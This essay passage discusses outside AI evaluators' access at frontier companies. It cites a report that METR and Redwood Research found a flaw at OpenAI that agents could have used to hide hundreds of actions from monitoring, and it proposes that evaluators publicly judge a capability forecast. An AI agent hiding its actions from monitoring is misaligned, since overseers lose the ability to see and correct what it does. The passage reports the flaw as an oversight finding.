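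The early signs are mixed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. But outside reviewers have found things a company might prefer to keep quiet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

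Amodei proposed using the evaluators to check safety practices, and nobody has asked them to judge his forecast. Anthropic could ask the METR team to state publicly, on 1 July 2027, whether any Anthropic model passes Greenblatt's three tests. A yes would settle the matter. A no would cover only Anthropic, so evaluators at OpenAI, Google and other leading developers would have to answer the same question.
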